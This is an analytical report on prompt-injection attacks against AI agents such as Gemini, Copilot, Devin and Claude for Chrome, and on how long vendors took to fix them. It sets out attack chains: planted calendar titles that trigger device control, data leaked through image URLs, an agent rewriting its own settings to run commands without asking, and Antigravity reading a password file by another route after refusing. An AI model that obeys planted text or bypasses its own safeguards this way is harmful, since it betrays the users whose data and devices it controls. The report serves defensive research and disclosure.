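In February 2025 three researchers told Google that a calendar invitation could make its Gemini assistant open the windows in someone's home. Like other agent exploits, the attack combined an instruction planted where the assistant would read it, permission for the assistant to do what the attacker wanted, and an exit, which is a route by which data leaves or an action takes effect. Developers can restrict permissions and exits with ordinary engineering, although this makes the assistant less useful. So far they have made planted instructions work less often but have not stopped them.

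### Why a model follows a stranger's text

Suppose a user asks Gemini what is on the calendar this week. The software around the model combines Google's rules for the assistant, the user's question and the titles of the week's events into one text. The model breaks this text into short pieces called tokens and bases its response on all of them. Markers show where the question ends and the titles begin, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned how much weight to give them only from examples. A title can therefore influence the response in the same way as the question does.

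Databases once had a similar weakness. Websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a database command, so a visitor who typed part of a command could change what the database did. Programmers fixed this by sending the database a command with a blank in it and sending the visitor's text separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value and never runs it, but a language model has no equivalent place to put text so that it can't be followed as an instruction.

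Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in calendar events, but it shouldn't make the model ignore everything in them. If an event's description asks guests to bring a signed form, a good assistant will remind the user about the form. Whether the model should act on a sentence depends on what the user would want, which it can misjudge.

### How an invitation opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. Their imagined attacker has a laptop, knows the victim's email address and isn't an expert in AI. The window attack took four steps:

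1. The attacker sent an invitation with the planted text in its title, and Google Calendar added the event.
2. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini fetched the titles.
3. The planted title imitated the end of the event list, so that the rest looked like a request from the user. It told Gemini to wait until the user typed an everyday word such as "thanks".
4. The user thanked Gemini, which opened the window through Google Home, Google's system for controlling household devices.

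The wait bypassed one of Google's safeguards. Gemini has a main model that plans and several specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for the home. Only the main model can start an agent, so the calendar agent couldn't operate the window itself. But it passed its output, including the planted text, to the main model, which acted on that text when the user next wrote something.

With similar invitations, the researchers turned on a boiler, deleted events, found the user's approximate location and started a Zoom call that showed the user on video. They also stole the titles of six meetings by having Gemini add them to a web address and then open it. The address was on a server that recorded every visit. They stole the subject line of an email the same way, using text planted in the subject line of another email.

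### How serious were the attacks?

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 threats using a method they adapted from car security. Each threat's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as the equipment, expertise and preparation an attacker needs. Most of the attacks averaged 2.5, just above the cut-off of 2.4 for "very likely".

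| Rating | Threats |
|---|---|
| Critical | Video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, switching on lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file |
| Low | False information stored in Gemini's long-term memory |

The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is, not how often criminals will try it. The researchers also didn't carry out all 14 attacks. They inferred from their theft of emails that the worm was possible, and relied on someone else's earlier demonstration for the attack on Gemini's memory. The ratings are still a fair warning, because the attacks the researchers did carry out worked on a product in public use.

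### Google's response

The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop defences and met the researchers on 6 March. On 26 June, Google told them in a statement for their paper that the defences had already reached all users. The response therefore took at most 124 days, though Google did not give dates for the individual defences.

Google's defences covered all three parts of the exploit. A classifier trained to recognise malicious instructions was meant to filter out the planted text. Gemini would ask users to confirm sensitive actions, such as controlling a device or working across several apps. Google also got better at detecting and removing suspicious links, which made it harder to send data out through a web address.

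Google called the techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' videos of them working. It tested its defences by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. This is good evidence that the reported attacks stopped working, but weaker evidence that the defences would stop new kinds of attack.

The researchers estimated that their five proposed defences would lower the average likelihood score from 2.5 to about 1.17, leaving no threat rated above medium. But this rests on their judgement that an attacker would then need powerful computers, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The cut-off for "unlikely" is 1.2, so one more point on any of the six factors would make the attacks "moderately likely" and return the worst of them to a high rating.

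### The second calendar attack

Miggo's attack on Gemini, published on 19 January 2026, also used a calendar invitation, but the planted text was in the event's description. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* explains that the attack got round the calendar's privacy controls and made Gemini create a new event that leaked a summary of the victim's private meetings. Google confirmed the problem and put defences in place, according to CyberInsider.

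| Attack | Planted instruction | Permissions it used | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | Event title | Control household devices | A command to the window |
| Stealing meeting titles | Titles of two events | Read the calendar, open web pages | A web address containing the titles |
| Miggo's attack | Event description | Read private meetings, create events | A new calendar event |

Miggo's attack took data out through an ordinary calendar feature, so removing suspicious links wouldn't have stopped it. If Miggo tested Gemini after June 2025, the attack also got past the defences Google had built in response to the first study.

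### A channel for people becomes a route to their assistants

By default, Google Calendar adds events sent by strangers, which made these attacks easier, and Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep that setting. The known-senders option would have kept a stranger's event, and the text planted in it, off the calendar.

A safer calendar default wouldn't have stopped everyone. A jealous spouse or a boss who wants to know where an employee is would usually be a known sender already. Strangers could still have reached Gemini through email, which it also reads.

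The assistant also makes the open default more dangerous than it was in 2019. A fake receipt does no serious harm until somebody calls the number on it, but a planted instruction can take effect when the user asks an ordinary question about their week. In the invented example of 1,000 invitations, the known-senders rule was worthwhile only if more than five in six invitations from strangers were spam. If assistants raised the average cost of a spam event from $1 to $5, the rule would be worthwhile if more than half were spam.

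### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions or use another model to filter them out. Both approaches often do very well in their developers' own tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against planted instructions and against users who try to make a model break its rules. In the original tests, attacks on most of these defences had success rates close to zero. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks for each defence and repeatedly adjusted them based on the results. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

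One training method let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of adapted attacks. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Filters struggle because a planted instruction can look like an ordinary office notice, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also block genuine notices. More than 500 people competed to attack some of the defences by hand, and together they succeeded in every scenario.

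The tests were deliberately harsh. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and some could see how suspicious the filter rated each attempt. An ordinary scammer has neither advantage, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the results make it hard to trust a low attack success rate from a test that uses only known attacks.

Models have improved since then, although their developers' figures come from tests that differ in difficulty and in the number of attempts they allow:

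| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, a security company | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a computer's screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, as reported with Opus 5 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, as reported with Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
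| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | OpenAI's tests of planted instructions | Average over attempts | 2.9% to 3.8% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, come from VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports the figures Anthropic published in July 2026 for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's results from August. In September, Anthropic described a newer model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on an outside test of planted instructions.

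The 0% attack success rate for browser agents is impressive, but the true rate may not be zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, a true rate as high as about 2.3% could still plausibly produce no successes. Real attackers also repeat whatever works instead of choosing attacks at random. The same model family had very different results in other settings. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers eventually succeeded in more than half of the tests where it operated a computer through its screen.

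### What a 1% to 3% failure rate means

Even if a defence fails only a few per cent of the time, an attacker who keeps trying can have a high chance of getting through. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
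|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 69 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 35 |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | 23 |

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has resisted 50 versions of an attack will probably resist the next. For Opus 4.5, where a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the formula works fairly well for a few attempts but overestimates the risk of many. Even so, a 63% success rate for attackers is a poor result for software with access to someone's email.

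Published rates also differ in whether they cover one attempt or several. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. By the formula, that is about 0.13% per attempt, or one in 740. OpenAI's figures are averages over attempts, so readers can't use the two companies' results to rank their models.

An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can try many people once each. Check Point counted 740,000 malicious calendar emails in early October 2026. If all of them had carried planted instructions, AI assistants had read one in ten, and 1% of those had worked, the attackers would have had about 740 successes in two weeks. Sending one more invitation costs almost nothing, so a low success rate wouldn't put them off.

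According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. An assistant that can do serious damage therefore needs protection that still works when the model follows injected instructions.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle. Once an agent has read text from an untrusted source, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build this into an agent. All six make it less flexible:

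| Pattern | How it works | What a calendar assistant would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It could open the calendar but not summarise it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | It couldn't change the plan because of something in an event |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | It would lose any detail that doesn't fit the restricted answer |
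| Two models | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside text, and another reads the text without having any tools | The planning model couldn't base decisions on what an event says |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the outside text | It could handle only situations that the program anticipates |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once the model has chosen an action | It might lose details of the request that it needs for a good reply |

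Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Under "plan, then execute", the assistant first decides on two actions, reading today's calendar and emailing the result to the boss's address. Instructions that an attacker has planted in an event title can't add a third action, such as opening a window, or change the address to a stranger's, but they can still change what the email says.

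The pattern would also have stopped the window attack during the user's first request, because a question about the week's events needs no access to the window. But the planted text was written to take effect at the user's next message. If the event titles were still in the conversation when Gemini planned its response to "thanks", the attack could have worked. The protection therefore has to cover the whole conversation, for instance by keeping outside text away from the model that plans.

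None of these patterns would suit a user who says, "Read Anna's email and do whatever she asks," because that request gives Anna's text control over the agent, which the patterns prevent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation. They doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

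A less restrictive approach is to ask the user before each sensitive action, as Google did. That keeps the assistant flexible, but people often approve requests out of habit. Nassi and colleagues also suggest a short countdown with a cancel button and a way to undo actions, which works well for a boiler setting but not for a stolen email.

### A test with working accounts

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban tested these risks in May 2026 on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. They installed it on a server with working test accounts for email and group chats and a small cryptocurrency wallet, then ran 169 attacks with each of five models. The attacker's goals included forwarding a summary of private emails, switching off the firewall and sending cryptocurrency to a stranger.

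| Where the instruction was | Attacks per model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Public code | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| File on the server | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Web page | 50 | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 29.6% |

Group chats were the worst channel because OpenClaw gave messages from other people in a group the same label as messages from its own user, whereas it labelled emails and web pages as tool results. The models then treated a stranger's message as a request from the user. A better model wouldn't necessarily help, but OpenClaw's developers could correct the label.

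Group-chat attacks have a large effect on the overall figures. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6, at 10.7% (18 of 169), and 15 of those 18 came through group chats. Without the group-chat attacks, its rate is about 2% (3 of 154). The rate for GPT-5.3-Codex, against which 46 attacks succeeded, would still be about 20%, so the choice of model mattered a great deal for attacks from other sources.

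Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for suspicious text and a gate that checked every action before it happened. The gate applied fixed rules about each action's tool, data and purpose, then allowed the action, blocked it or asked a person to review it. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. In 123 ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted 9 of 899 actions.

That is a strong result, but a real deployment would probably do worse. The researchers wrote seven of the rules for the resources in their own test, and didn't let attackers adapt to the defence. Those rules left out many of the tools in the ordinary tasks, so an agent that handles sensitive accounts all day would be interrupted more often. Someone also has to review the actions the gate holds back.

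### Which parts can be closed

The division of work also matters because the company that trains a model often doesn't build the agent or run the calendar the agent reads.

| Part of the exploit | Closed or only reduced? | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' events on the calendar | Can be closed by a safer default, though known senders still get through | The calendar company, or an organisation's administrator |
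| Strangers' text labelled as the user's own | Can be closed | The agent's developer |
| The model following planted text | Only reduced so far | The model's developer, through training, and the agent's developer, through filters |
| Permissions the task doesn't need | Can be closed, with a loss of flexibility | The agent's developer, or users who switch tools off |
| Permissions the task does need | Only reduced, by rules and requests for approval | The agent's developer and the user |
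| Known exits, such as web addresses that carry data | Can be closed one by one | The agent's developer |
| Exits through ordinary features, such as new events | Can be closed only by restricting the feature | The agent's developer and the company that runs the service |
| False statements in the assistant's answer | Only reduced | The model's developer, and users who check the answer |

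## How quickly have AI developers fixed agent exploits so far?

AI developers' documented fixes for reported exploits have mostly taken between two weeks and five months. That range excludes reports that developers ignored, rejected or only partly dealt with. OpenAI left one leak in ChatGPT at least partly open for more than two years.

### One leak in four products

Chat assistants often show images in their answers. The model writes the image's web address, and the user's browser fetches the image automatically. Planted instructions can make the model add private text from the conversation to an address on the attacker's server. The meeting titles leaked from Gemini in much the same way.

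Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported this leak to four companies in 2023. He tested the same weakness each time, so these cases are easier to compare than most.

| Product | Reported | What the company did | Time from report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 8 April 2023 | Announced a fix to Rehberger on 15 June 2023 | 68 days |
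| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Early April 2023 | Marked it "won't fix", then partly fixed the web version in December 2023 | About 8 months to the partial fix |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 12 July 2023 | Closed the report after a fix on 26 July 2023 | 14 days |
| Vertex AI (Google) | 30 August 2023 | Confirmed a fix on 19 October 2023 | At most 50 days |
| ChatGPT, ways round the partial fix | October 2024 | Had not fixed some of them by 1 August 2025 | At least 9 months |

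Each company chose a different remedy. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Microsoft allowed images only from a few of its own addresses, so the assistant could still show pictures it had made for the user. Anthropic made Claude wait for a click before loading an image, which Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* calls imperfect but good enough to stop the automatic leak. Google stopped the Vertex AI tool from displaying images and links, which was easy because the tool didn't need them. Google may have been faster than the table suggests. In Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, Rehberger guesses that the fix was in place when Google paid his reward on 16 September, 17 days after his report.

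OpenAI's partial fix checked each address before the browser loaded it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes a quick test with 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit. Nine got through, so an attacker could still leak a short text one character at a time. The check ran only in the web version, which left the iPhone app as exposed as before.

In October 2024, Rehberger reported several ways around the check to OpenAI. The check trusted some entire domains, including one where anyone can rent storage from Microsoft and read the log of visits. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reports that some of these bypasses still worked in August 2025, and that OpenAI had not answered his requests for updates over the previous month. By then ChatGPT had begun to draw on users' past conversations,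 so the same leak could expose those too.

Engineering difficulty can't explain much of OpenAI's delay, since the three other companies had working fixes within 68 days. Blocking outside images may have looked like a bigger drawback for ChatGPT than for a developers' tool like Vertex AI. But Bing Chat had to show images too, and Microsoft found a way to keep showing the useful ones.

### The same leak in new products

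The leak kept reappearing in different products. Software developer Simon Willison's blog page *19 posts tagged “johann-rehberger”* lists it in GitHub's Copilot Chat in June 2024 and in Google's AI Studio that August. In December 2024, xAI closed Rehberger's reports about its Grok assistant as "Informational". The same month, Anthropic fixed the leak in Claude's iPhone app, almost 17 months after fixing it on the web. In November 2025, another researcher found it in Antigravity, Google's new programming tool.

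mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that companies shouldn't call a prompt injection "fixed" at all. If a company blocks one planted text, somebody will find another that works, often on the same day, and users will think they are safe. This is right about the planted text but not about the exit. Once Microsoft had restricted Bing Chat's images, the wording of the attack no longer mattered, because the browser would not contact the attacker's server. The weakness of such a fix is that it covers one exit in one product, and companies launch new products faster than they seem to pass on the lesson.

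### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, leak private files. When Copilot read the email while searching the user's mail, it put private data into a web address, then hid where the instructions had come from. The user didn't have to click on anything. Aim called the attack EchoLeak, and Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products.

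Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. It first attempted a fix in April, then discovered further problems in May. Information Security Buzz dates the final fix to May, which would mean the fix took about four months. Both figures are well above the roughly six weeks Google needs to fix a typical Chrome flaw, and close to the 124 days at most that Google took to address the Gemini calendar attacks.

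Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said five months was a very long time to fix a flaw like this. He thought it took that long partly because the attack was new, so it took time to get the right Microsoft teams involved and explain the problem to them. That is plausible for the attack as a whole, but Microsoft had closed a similar route for leaking data in Bing Chat 19 months before Aim's report, so part of the problem should have been familiar to someone there. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers.

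### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Rehberger published a report almost every day on flaws in AI agents, mostly agents that write and run code. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. Their titles, other posts on the blog and a notice from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, settle what happened in some of the cases:

| Outcome | Products | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Company had fixed the flaw by October 2025 | Amp (3), GitHub Copilot, Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's Kiro | At least 6 |
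| Flaw still open at publication | ChatGPT, Devin (3) | At least 4 |

These are minimum counts, so they can't be turned into a fix rate. Two more flaws, in Cursor and Claude Code, have CVE numbers, which show that someone accepted them as vulnerabilities but not how long a fix took. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) summarised the first 15 posts and found that companies had fixed some flaws but "in an alarming number of cases" had not done so within 90 or 120 days. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the conference paper on the project, describes responses ranging from rapid fixes to none.

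Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot in which planted text made the agent edit its own settings file so that it would run any command without asking the user for permission. Amazon Q had a flaw with the same result. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* reports that AWS patched it without issuing a CVE number, which makes a fix harder for customers to notice. AWS did publish a notice, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro*, in October 2025. According to a copy on OffSeq, the fix requires the developer to confirm the risky commands before they run. This stops the agent from running them silently, but it relies on people reading the requests, which they often don't.

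Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, had the worst record. Rehberger reported its flaws on 6 April 2025. Cognition acknowledged them within days but then left his questions about a fix unanswered for more than 120 days. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes how a web page could take control of Devin while it was researching a website for a user. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* covers the theft of passwords and keys, and its *AI Kill Chain in Action* shows Devin putting its own files on the open internet.

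Willison thought that companies mostly left a flaw unfixed when fixing it would make the tool much less useful. A coding agent is valuable partly because it can run any command and visit any site, and attackers want those same abilities. This probably explains some of the open cases, but we can't check this for Devin because Cognition gave no reason.

The case of Windsurf, another coding tool, suggests that some delays have a simpler cause. HiddenLayer (2025) found that hidden text in a project's introductory file could make Windsurf's assistant look up a secret key and send it to a stranger, even with automatic execution switched off. HiddenLayer reported this on 1 August 2025, followed up two weeks later, and published on 17 October without having received a reply. Tenable (2025) also reported a flaw in Windsurf, and on 5 September it suggested that the assistant ask the user before opening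 a web page. Tenable's record ends with two requests for an update in October. Asking for approval would have inconvenienced users only slightly, so the tool's usefulness is a weak explanation for this delay.

### Reports that developers turned down

In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor showed that a web page posing as a technical guide could make Google's coding tool Antigravity collect a programmer's passwords and send them to an outside address. The instructions were in one-pixel type. Antigravity normally refused to open the file with the passwords, so its model ran a command that read the file another way. The outside address was on Antigravity's default list of trusted sites.

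Google's reward program already listed data leaks and code execution through planted instructions in Antigravity as "known issues" that it was working to fix, so researchers could not earn rewards for reporting them. Yet the researcher who reported the image leak said Google had flagged it as intended behaviour. Google had also given two different answers about Config Connector. The list of known issues warned anyone who read it, but gave no date for a fix.

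Anthropic's clearest refusal to fix a flaw concerned Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that let the Claude desktop app use other programs. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published by the browser security company LayerX on 9 February 2026, describes an attack through Google Calendar. A user asks Claude to check their latest events and "take care of it". One event contains instructions to download and run a program, and Claude passes them to an extension that can run commands on the computer. LayerX gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, counted 50 affected extensions, and argued that calendar data should never reach such an extension without the user's consent.

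Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic said the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". Anthropic called the system a local development tool whose users choose what to install and what permissions to give, and a spokesperson added that a victim must have deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without asking permission. Roy Paz of LayerX responded that AI tools need deep access to sensitive data to make people more productive, but that AI companies don't see themselves as responsible for users' security if that data is compromised.

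Anthropic has a point about severity. A score of 10 suggests that any user is exposed, while this attack needs a particular set of extensions, a permission the user has granted and a vague request. Anthropic's description of the product is less convincing. When it introduced Desktop Extensions, it presented them as a fix for a system that non-technical users largely couldn't use, and replaced the old installation steps with a double click. Someone who installs an extension that way is unlikely to foresee that a stranger's calendar event could trigger it. Neither company appears to have announced a change since February. If there has been none, the exploit has been public and unfixed for about ten months.

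### Claude for Chrome

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in four ways within about ten days in July 2026. One of the agents was Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act on websites where the user is already logged in.

LayerX found that any other extension in the browser, even one with no special permissions, could give Claude instructions. It named the flaw ClaudeBleed and reported it on 27 April, and Anthropic released a new version on 6 May, according to LatestLY (2026). Nine days is fast, but LayerX said the fix was partial and the flaw could still be exploited.

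The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's change still let outsiders make Claude do nine fixed tasks, though no longer anything they liked. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Claude started a task when the user clicked a button, but didn't check whether a person had clicked it. The company Manifold Security showed that another extension could fake the click, and proposed a one-line fix.

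Manifold reported the problem to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and closed it, saying it was already tracking the problem under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix". Before 9 June, it marked the internal ClaudeBleed report as resolved. But eight releases after the version Manifold tested, the relevant code was identical, and there was still no patch on 14 July. Much the same happened when Meta closed the WhatsApp report as a duplicate.

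The danger to an ordinary user was limited. The victim must already have a malicious extension, and Claude asks for approval before it reads anything unless the user has switched on "Act without asking". But the flaw was in ordinary software that failed to check a click. A better model would not have helped and was not needed, so the unsolved problem of planted instructions doesn't excuse the delay.

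Developers handled some other exploits reported in 2026 better. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* records that Anthropic fixed an earlier flaw in the same extension in January. In August, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reported that all three companies had released mitigations for attacks presented at the Black Hat security conference. Anthropic issued several patches, Google changed which environments its agent trusts, and OpenAI tightened its own workflows and documented that agents should treat a certain instruction file as untrusted.

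### What a median leaves out

| Exploit | Reported | State when last checked | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Fixed in May or June 2025 | 90 to 161 |
| Calendar attacks, Gemini | 22 February 2025 | Fixed by 26 June 2025 | At most 124 |
| Devin | 6 April 2025 | Open on 8 August 2025 | More than 124 |
| Windsurf, HiddenLayer's report | 1 August 2025 | Open on 17 October 2025 | More than 77 |
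| Shopping assistant of an unnamed retailer | 13 March 2026 | Open on 16 July 2026 | More than 125 |
| ClaudeBleed, Claude for Chrome | 27 April 2026 | Partly fixed, still usable on 14 July 2026 | More than 78 |
| Faked click, Claude for Chrome | 21 May 2026 | Open on 14 July 2026 | More than 54 |

The retailer's case comes from SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026). Antigravity and Desktop Extensions are missing because the dates of the first reports aren't public.

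A median time to fix for these exploits would, like the Chrome figure, leave out open cases, and that can make a company look much faster than it is. Suppose researchers report ten flaws to a company on the same day. The company fixes six of them, after 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 days, and ignores the other four. The median for the six fixed cases is 35 days, but the median for all ten is 55 days, because the four open cases will take longer than any of the six.

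If the company fixes the other four after 400 days, its published median rises from 35 to 55. Its record seems to get worse because it did the remaining work, while a company that never fixes its difficult reports would keep the better figure. The share of reports still open after a set time is more informative. In this example, it is 40% after 90 days.

The real cases show the same effect. Together with the four products that had the image leak, the table gives 11 exploits with known report dates. Companies had fixed five, in a median of about 68 days, and the other six were still open when last checked. If we count those six as lasting only until their last check, the median for all 11 is about 78 days. The true median is at least that long, and depends on when the companies fixed the six, if they have.

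Even the median of all 11 is weak evidence about agent exploits in general, because researchers chose which ones to look for and when to publish. They tend to pick well-known products that they expect to be able to exploit. Aim held back EchoLeak until Microsoft had fully fixed it, so that case could only be recorded as fixed. Rehberger published after about 120 days whether or not there was a fix, so his cases could be recorded as unfixed. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) says that one aim was to expose unresponsive companies. Developers would therefore look more reliable in a collection of cases published like Aim's than in one of cases published like Rehberger's.

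### Counting every company contacted

One way to reduce this problem is to report the same kind of flaw to many companies and count every company, whatever its response. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI agents that manage email. Its attack imitates a technical notice, such as a warning that the mailbox is full, and presents the attacker's request as the fix instead of ordering the agent to do something forbidden. In controlled trials the attack worked 353 times out of 480 (74%), while older methods worked in less than 9% of trials. It took over all 63 email applications tested, after fewer than two attempts on average.

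The researchers contacted 67 vendors:

| Vendors | Contacted | Acknowledged the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks for building agents | 4 | 4 |
| Email applications | 63 | 18 (29%) |
| All | 67 | 22 (33%) |

The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, but the companies had not fixed the corresponding flaws when the study came out. Wu and colleagues withheld the numbers so that attackers couldn't use them to find targets. They don't give the dates of their reports, so the study can't be used to measure how long fixes take, and some of the vendors that didn't respond may have been working on fixes. The researchers built a defense that checks whether the mailbox is full, according to the mail provider, and whether the proposed action fits the user's request. It stopped the attack in all 480 trials, while filters that only looked for suspicious text barely helped.

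Companies that don't reply may have nobody assigned to read the reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that make the underlying models did best, with only 8% lacking a channel. Even a very large company can be hard to reach. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger describes having to search the project's page for an email address and, after some correspondence, being told to submit his report through an outside service.

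Where policies do mention AI, they treat planted instructions differently from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% of 14 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% of 11 |

The distinction between jailbreaks and planted instructions is partly reasonable. Google explains in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, whereas the victim of a planted instruction is someone else. Google also doubts that it can fully prevent jailbreaks, and OpenAI excludes some AI problems because it can't fix them directly. But that difficulty would also be a reason to exclude planted instructions, since no developer has yet completely stopped models from following them.

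The percentages are also based on very few policies. The 71% is 10 of the 14 policies that take a position, and those 10 are less than 4% of the vendors in the study. At the great majority of vendors, a researcher who finds a way to plant instructions in an agent can't tell from the policy whether the company will treat it as a flaw.

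## Are AI developers under the same pressures as phone companies and platforms?

AI developers control their products far more than phone companies control calls, but they share some of the same reasons to delay fixing abuse. A company that runs an AI assistant on its own servers can change it for every user in a day, whereas one American phone company can't stop calls with false numbers while thousands of others pass them on. But AI developers compete to offer agents with wide powers, and when somebody hijacks an agent, the user usually bears the loss. Many agents also connect to their tools through a shared standard, which lets each company involved leave safety to the others.

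### Control over the product

When Anthropic stopped Claude's website from loading images automatically in 2023, everyone who used the site was protected at once, whereas Microsoft's AutoRun update had to reach a huge number of separate computers. But central control doesn't guarantee a fast fix. Microsoft ran Copilot on its own servers and still took four or five months to fix EchoLeak.

A developer can also limit who gets a new feature. When Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it reported that planted instructions had succeeded in 23.6% of its tests without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. It gave the extension to only 1,000 subscribers at first and blocked it from some kinds of website, including financial services. By December it had opened the extension to all paying subscribers. Restricting a feature is easiest before many people rely on it. Google Calendar's default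 is harder to change because honest strangers have used it for years.

The developer has less control when an agent runs on customers' own computers or uses add-ons from other companies. Anthropic can change Claude itself in a day, but the maker of an add-on has to fix it, and users may have to install the new version.

### Customers who can leave

Businesses that use AI agents pay the developer and also suffer when an attacker takes control of an agent, whereas victims of scam texts usually aren't customers of the company that let the text through. This difference should make AI developers more responsive, much as Microsoft had reason to block macros that criminals were using to attack its business customers.

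But leaving helps a customer only if a rival is safer, and developers' published test results differ too much for buyers to tell which product is safer. When the British payments regulator published each bank's fraud record, Frontier Economics found little evidence that customers switched banks. No AI developer appears to have disclosed losing a significant number of customers over planted instructions.

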